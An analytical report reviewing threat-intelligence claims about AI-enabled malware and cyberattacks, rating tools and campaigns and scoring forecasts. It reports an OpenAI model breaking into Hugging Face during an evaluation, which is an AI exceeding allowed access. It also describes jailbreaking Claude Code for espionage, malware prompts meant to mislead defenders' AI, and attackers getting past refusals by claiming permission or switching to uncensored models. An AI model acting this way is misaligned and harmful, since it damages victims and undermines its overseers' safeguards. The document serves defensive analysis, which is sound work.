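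Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, reported in its press release *Synthetic Identity Document Fraud Surges 300% in the U.S* (2025) that this type of fraud rose 311% in North America between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The global rise was 195%, according to SC Media's *AI-driven ID fraud surges 195% globally*.

A 311% rise means about four times as many cases, but the release does not include the number of cases in North America. Sumsub counted cases on its own platform, so better detection or a different mix of customers could explain part of the increase. The percentage also does not measure financial losses.

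Recorded Future also misapplied the figure by using a number for fake documents to support a point about synthetic identities. Sumsub distinguishes fake documents, such as an AI-made image of a passport, from synthetic identities, which are invented people assembled from real and false details.

Its next figure, a more than tenfold rise in deepfake-enabled fraud since the start of 2024, probably also comes from Sumsub. The press release first gives 1,100% as the rise for the United States, but further down gives 1,100% for North America and 700% for the United States.

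Later data suggest a change in fraudsters' methods more than a rise in fraud. Sumsub (2025) reported in November that the overall rate of identity fraud was stabilising, while high-quality attacks had risen by 180%. SC Media also noted that traditional forgery was declining in most regions. These findings fit the idea of AI as a force multiplier much better than the 300% figure alone does.

### What counts as AI malware

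Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines AI malware as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI for its core development or while it runs. It lists five types: LLM-Translated, LLM-Generated, LLM-Deployed, LLM-Driven and LLM-Embedded. The first two names suggest that a model converted or wrote the code. LLM-Driven malware queries a model for instructions as it runs, while LLM-Embedded malware carries its own model and runs it on the victim's machine.

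Recorded Future knew of no confirmed LLM-Embedded malware, meaning malware that carries its own model. Most of the AI malware it examined contacts a remote model, which gives defenders a connection to block and the provider a chance to cut off access. LLM-Embedded malware would remove both opportunities.

Half of the definition is hard to apply because finished malware may show no sign that a model helped write it. Any list of known AI malware will therefore lean towards programs that show signs of AI use, such as containing prompts or contacting an AI service. Check Point recommends assuming that AI was involved even when there is no visible trace.

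### AIM3 and five test cases

Between July and November 2025, Recorded Future counted four announcements of "first-ever" AI malware or AI attacks. Its AI Malware Maturity Model, AIM3, sorts such cases into five levels:

1. **Experimenting:** attackers or researchers build prototypes and toy examples.
2. **Adopting:** attackers use generative AI for familiar work, such as writing phishing emails, researching targets and coding.
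3. **Optimizing:** attackers make AI part of the attack itself, for example by having a model write commands while the malware runs.
4. **Transforming:** "AI-native" frameworks plan several steps and use tools, with a human involved.
5. **Scaling:** AI systems run whole campaigns without human oversight.

Recorded Future placed nearly all the cases it examined at Levels 1 to 3. The only Level 4 case was a disputed espionage campaign run through Anthropic's Claude Code, and there were no Level 5 cases.

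The table compares five of its ratings with what the AI does and with the evidence that anyone has used the tool in an attack. Any status in the last column is the one Google Threat Intelligence Group assigned in November 2025.

| Tool | What the AI does | AIM3 level | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Writes the ransomware's scripts during the attack | 1 | "Experimental"; an academic prototype |
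| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | 1 | "Experimental" |
| FRUITSHELL | Nothing; the malware carries fixed prompts meant to mislead a defender's AI | 2 | "Observed in operations" |
| Lamehug | Writes commands for collecting information and documents | 3 | "Observed in operations" |
| Villager | Plans and carries out multi-step attacks | 3 | About 10,000 downloads |

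The ratings mix how deeply AI is built into a tool with whether attackers use the tool in real operations. PROMPTFLUX is designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, yet it is rated below FRUITSHELL, which only carries fixed text. This makes sense if the scale measures use. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX was still in development, with its self-rewriting function switched off, and that it could not yet compromise a victim's device, while attackers have used FRUITSHELL in real operations. But FRUITSHELL does not need a model to run, and Recorded Future's only reason for the rating is that FRUITSHELL's developers were aware of LLMs. FRUITSHELL probably does not meet the company's own definition of AI malware.

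Lamehug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, also received its rating largely because of who used it. Google's analysts saw APT28, a Russian state hacking group, use it against Ukraine, and called this their first sighting of malware querying an LLM in a live operation. Recorded Future reports the attribution to APT28 with only moderate confidence. The AI contributed little, since Lamehug sent fixed requests to an open-weight model for routine commands that a programmer could have written in advance. It reached the model through an online service run by the company Hugging Face, so a provider could still have intervened.

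PromptLock, by contrast, uses AI ambitiously but has no known criminal use. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, and researchers soon identified it as a prototype for an academic paper. It matches the program that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built at New York University and described in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). Their program uses an LLM to survey the victim's machine, pick out valuable files, attack them and write a personalised ransom note without a human operator. They used open models partly because commercial providers block such requests and suspend accounts.

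The experiment did not automate a whole campaign, although it sounds like Level 5. It began after the initial infection and left out spreading to other machines, evading security software and collecting the ransom. Level 1 fairly describes how seriously anyone has used PromptLock, but it understates what the program does.

Recorded Future has not been consistent about PromptLock either. Its February 2026 report gives it as an example of "ransomware campaigns that integrate AI into their attack chains", but also links to the article that calls it a proof of concept.

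In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) described Villager as a tool from a Chinese group for testing a network's defences by attacking it. An operator types in a goal, and an AI model divides it into tasks, chooses the tools and makes a new plan if something fails. Recorded Future puts Villager at Level 3 because it calls an LLM and uses agents. By design, however, Villager belongs at Level 4, and Recorded Future itself calls it "AI-native", the phrase it uses to define that level.

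The lack of evidence of real attacks might justify a lower rating. Regalado and Rousseau wrote that Villager was in "active use on VirusTotal", but anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal for scanning, so its presence there does not show that anyone used it against a real target. The 10,030 downloads in two months could include some by curious researchers and legitimate testers. But if the rating required proof of criminal use, Villager would belong near PromptLock at Level 1. Neither question alone leads to a Level 3 rating.

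A low level on a single scale can mean either that the AI does little or that nobody has deployed the tool yet, so separate ratings for the AI's role and real-world use would be clearer. If criminals started using PromptLock, its rating would presumably rise even if its code stayed the same. The concentration at Levels 1 to 3 is therefore weak evidence about what AI malware could do.

### Malware in 2026

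Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) again put most AI malware at Levels 1 to 3, although it found more experimentation than a year earlier. PromptSpy, an Android program, uses Gemini to interpret what is on the phone's screen and work out how to make the malware harder to remove. Attackers who targeted Ukrainian organisations with CANFAIL filled it with LLM-written decoy code to confuse analysts. In both cases, attackers used AI to solve a narrow problem in an otherwise familiar attack.

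A count by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also suggests limited use. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use. Judging whether AI malware does worse than other malware would require the same percentage for ordinary samples. Palo Alto also has a commercial interest in the reassuring part of this message, because it sells the existing detection methods that McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, promotes as able to stop AI-written code before it runs.

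In February 2026, Google's analysts had seen no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, the new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how attackers had shifted to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. This does not necessarily contradict Recorded Future's ratings, because attackers can use AI constantly for research, phishing and coding while the malware they send contains no AI.

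## What the findings imply for debates about AI risk

People use the force-multiplier and open-weight conclusions to decide how to defend against AI misuse. Events in 2026 left the force-multiplier argument's description of attackers badly out of date, though most of its advice still holds. The same events strengthened the open-weight argument.

### The force-multiplier argument

Recorded Future set out the force-multiplier argument when it introduced AIM3. It needs three premises:

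1. Most AI attacks that anyone has observed sit at Levels 1 to 3.
2. The observed attacks fairly represent the attacks that happen.
3. The pattern will hold long enough to plan by.

If all three are true, AI is a force multiplier, and defenders gain most from better patching, monitoring and access control. Recorded Future therefore advised defenders to assume that attackers use AI and to "double down on fundamental controls".

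### Do most attacks still sit at Levels 1 to 3?

In February 2026, Recorded Future wrote that fully autonomous AI attacks "remain theoretical rather than operational". In September its AIM3 ratings were still concentrated at Levels 1 to 3, though the scale is only a rough guide.

In its September report, Recorded Future's Insikt Group identified 215 software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. The count doesn't show whether AI contributed to the rise, because it includes any exploited flaw, regardless of how attackers found it or wrote the attack code. A quarter of the flaws were disclosed before 2025, including 17 in 2020 or earlier. Better detection could account for some of the increase.

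Defenders' use of AI may also have contributed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox that were found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, compared with 22 after tests with an older Claude model. Published flaws give attackers more to choose from. Investigators need more direct evidence, such as recovered prompts, to show that attackers themselves used AI.

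*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. Its creator introduced it in a newsletter, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026). AI did attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%). In the others, it assisted a person.

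"Attack work" includes semi-autonomous attacks, some of which might rate only Level 3. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 incidents since 2023. So the first premise can still be true of most cases, but the upper levels of the scale are no longer nearly empty.

### The Claude Code espionage case

When Recorded Future first applied AIM3, its only Level 4 case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state hackers who had jailbroken Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the hackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools and let it carry out the attack, including running commands, moving through networks and deciding what data to collect. The hackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several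 countries.

Critics objected that people still had to intervene for about 10% of the campaign, and Recorded Future withheld a Level 5 rating for that reason. By February 2026 it was more dismissive, writing that no attacker had "credibly demonstrated a truly AI-orchestrated cyber operation". Whether that is right depends on how much human work "truly" allows. If people do a tenth of the work, the same staff could in principle run ten times as many operations, so cutting human work from 100% to 10% may matter more than eliminating the rest.

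The case also supports the force-multiplier view in one respect. The hackers used 30 recognised attack techniques, and dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The hackers differed from those attackers in how they had the agent link the techniques together.

### Unattended attacks in 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system the hackers built to study security fixes for widely used software, work out which flaws the fixes repaired and exploit those flaws automatically. The data the system had collected suggested that it targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. People built the system and supplied its access keys, but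 the attack otherwise fits AIM3's Level 5.

It may not have been the first. In August, Cisco's research unit Talos described Hephaestus, a toolkit that had spent months running several campaigns without human action, from researching victims to securing lasting access. It compromised organisations mainly in Southeast Asia. Google's claim seems to rest on the automatic discovery of flaws as well as their exploitation. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered three more autonomous or AI-assisted campaigns.

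These tools are still a minority. Miessler also tracks 154 open-source frameworks for AI-run attacks and has found 14 of them in real operations, with seven tied to confirmed breaches.

### Do the observed cases represent the rest?

A phishing email written by AI may look like any other, so ordinary AI assistance often goes uncounted. Autonomous attacks are easier to notice, because the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and journalists like to report a "first". The 45% for 2026 therefore probably overstates AI's role in the typical AI-assisted attack, which favours the force-multiplier argument. The database also relies heavily on single sources, with only 57 of its 289 incidents reported by two or more independent publishers.

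Anthropic's records offer a useful check, because a provider can see what attackers ask for even if no victim notices the attack. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the help Claude gave was with preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts had used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a victim's network. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample was not random.

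Talos studied prompt logs that careless attackers had left behind, and also found that attackers mostly used AI to write code, scale up existing schemes and search for vulnerabilities. The two samples have different biases, so their agreement is decent support for the second premise. Neither provides much evidence about skilled attackers who run their own models and remove their traces.

### How long will the pattern last?

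The third premise has held up worst. Between 2025 and 2026, incidents in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98, while those in which it carried out attack work rose from 13 to 79. A general increase in reporting cannot explain why the second group grew so much faster, though a particular interest in autonomous attacks might explain some of the difference.

Anthropic's records support the same conclusion. The share of banned attackers it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

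Recorded Future expected the trend to continue, writing that AI activity was clearly heading towards orchestration, in which AI coordinates the stages of an attack. But it misjudged the timing. Google reported an autonomous attack only nine months after Recorded Future had described such attacks as "theoretical", and security plans often have to last longer than nine months.

Tests of what models can do would have given earlier warning than counts of past attacks. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, during a model evaluation rather than a criminal attack. Barry writes that benchmarks and expert opinion had already led the research organisation Epoch AI to expect that models could do this.

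### Can a force multiplier change the scale of harm?

Describing AI as a "force multiplier" sets no limit on the damage it could do, even if it gives criminals no new techniques. Total harm is roughly the number of attempted attacks times the share that succeed times the average loss per successful attack. If AI lets criminals attempt ten times as many attacks, half as large a share succeeds, and the average loss stays the same, total harm is five times as high.

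There is good evidence that AI increases the number of attempted attacks. Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported a similar concern about weaker attackers in general.

The evidence on attackers' results is less alarming. One operator in Talos's logs had a list of 9,180 targets and, judging by the file names, obtained information from 54 of them, or 0.6%. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Attackers also have to turn access into money, and AI does not make that proportionally easier. Ransom payments fell in 2025 even as the number of new ransomware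 variants rose.

Researchers disagree about which attackers benefit most from AI. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with it. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the other parts of their risk score. But that score measures how worrying the model's help was, while Talos looked at what attackers managed to build. A beginner can get a lot of dangerous help and still use it poorly.

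An attack method that others already use can also be new to a particular attacker. In May 2026 Google's researchers reported the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026). Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. Like Insikt Group's 215, this count does not measure how many attackers used AI. But if AI gives ordinary criminals a method that once required an expert team, it does more than save them time.

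Recorded Future's practical advice holds up better than its description of attackers. The Russian-speaking hackers' system exploited flaws that already had fixes, so prompt patching would have been a good defence against it. But patching now has to be very fast, because attackers exploited 81 of the 215 vulnerabilities (38%) in Insikt Group's data before they were published in the main US database or within seven days afterwards. Recorded Future sensibly advised defenders in September to automate how they rank and fix flaws. Defenders also need barriers that limit what an intruder can do, because zero-days have no patch.

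### The open-weight argument

AI providers' safeguards have limited reach because providers can monitor and block only what happens on their own services, and some attackers run open-weight models elsewhere.

One objection to the first premise is that online hosts of open-weight models can also block misuse, as Hugging Face could have done with Lamehug. They can do this only until the attacker moves the model to a private machine.

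Providers also face the more awkward objection that their safeguards are weak even on their own services. In Talos's logs, attackers usually got what they wanted by claiming to have permission. The models sometimes refused, for instance when one operator asked for help attacking a live website, but not consistently. Anthropic has since added real-time filters that block some requests to its most capable models. Such improvements help only when attackers have to use the provider's model.

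The second premise is well established. CopyCop's operators host their own models, and the system in Google's November report combined leading models with locally hosted ones. Talos gives the clearest example of why attackers switch models. A commercial model refused to help a Spanish-speaking attacker find flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, so the attacker changed to an uncensored one and continued the attack. In at least one case, the new agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

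Many documented cases still involve commercial models, including Claude Code in the espionage campaign and Gemini in the PromptSpy malware. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 incidents for 2024, eight of which involved ChatGPT. But it identifies no model for 170 of its 289 incidents overall, so it can't be used to determine what share involve commercial models. Misuse of commercial models is also easier to document, because their providers keep records and publish their findings. Talos's logs have a similar bias, since they come from applications such as Claude Code.

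The commercial cases show that many attackers risk a ban to use these models, presumably because the models are better or more convenient. Blocking those attackers hinders them. It also produces evidence, since Anthropic could not have studied 832 malicious accounts without its own records. If attackers switch to running models on their own machines, the public record will contain fewer AI attacks whether or not fewer happen, and the second premise of the force-multiplier argument will become harder to defend.

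### The US–China gap and open models

The effect of a provider's safeguards depends on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones. Insikt Group's 2025 report *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* compared the two leading countries, and Recorded Future drew on it in its February 2026 summary. The summary considers private investment, access to advanced chips, national strategy and how widely developers adopt each country's models. It concludes that the United States leads, with China in close competition. China appears to be prioritizing wide adoption over building the most capable model.

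The summary's best evidence for that strategy comes from Hugging Face, where developers share open models. Modified versions of models from the Chinese company Alibaba outnumbered those based on Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI models combined. This measures popularity among developers rather than criminals, and CopyCop's operators, for example, seem to have chosen Llama 3, from the American company Meta.

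Since then, the gap has narrowed in hacking, the area that matters most here. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it, partly because of its hacking ability. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the same threshold of hacking ability by early autumn. Holding back Mythos therefore gave defenders a head start of roughly five months. The United States can keep its lead and still face this problem, because attackers only need a model that is good enough.

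Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that an open-weight Mythos would have accelerated risk but not caused a step change, since there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. One reason not to overstate the danger is that an attacker has to do more than find a flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit it. A few weeks is also too short a time to judge a model that nobody can withdraw.

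### Scoring the forecasts

Recorded Future reviewed seven of its forecasts for 2025, two of them about AI, and published the results, including the unflattering ones. The table lists those two forecasts with the company's main AI expectations for 2026, taken from the February report and *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (March 2026). The 2025 scores follow the company's own findings, and the 2026 scores reflect events up to early December.

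| Year | Forecast | Stated likelihood | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A major breach results from companies' own use of generative AI or from AI impersonation | Very likely | Attackers used AI and broke into online business software, but rarely combined the two | Wrong |
| 2025 | Companies and attackers use AI to speed up the move to modern code | Very likely | AI coding spread, but the move to safer programming languages remained slow | Half right |
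| 2026 | Full automation "remains out of reach" for criminals | None given | Talos and Google described unattended attacks | Wrong |
| 2026 | Malicious prompts increasingly replace malware as the preferred way in | None given | Exploited software flaws rose 34%, and familiar malware stayed prominent | Doubtful |
| 2026 | AI audio and video make impersonation fraud more convincing and scalable | Almost certain | Better tools make this plausible, but nobody has a good measure | Hard to test |
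| 2026 | The first data breach through AI agents results from overly permissive settings | Very likely | Depends on whose agents count | Unclear |

Neither 2025 forecast came fully true, which suggests overconfidence, since both were called "very likely", a term that implies a probability of at least 80%. If that confidence was justified and the forecasts were independent, the chance of neither coming fully true was at most 4%. However, they weren't independent, because both assumed that people would put AI to work quickly, and two forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration.

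The errors also went in opposite directions. In 2025 the company expected AI to matter sooner than it did, and in February 2026 it expected attackers to take longer to automate whole operations than they did. Readers therefore cannot correct its forecasts by discounting every warning about AI.

The March forecast about data breaches shows how much wording matters. If it covers agents that attackers run themselves, it was out of date when Recorded Future published it, because the Claude Code campaign had already happened. It makes more sense as a forecast about attackers hijacking a company's own agents, but then "overly permissive" needs a definition before anyone can judge whether the forecast came true.
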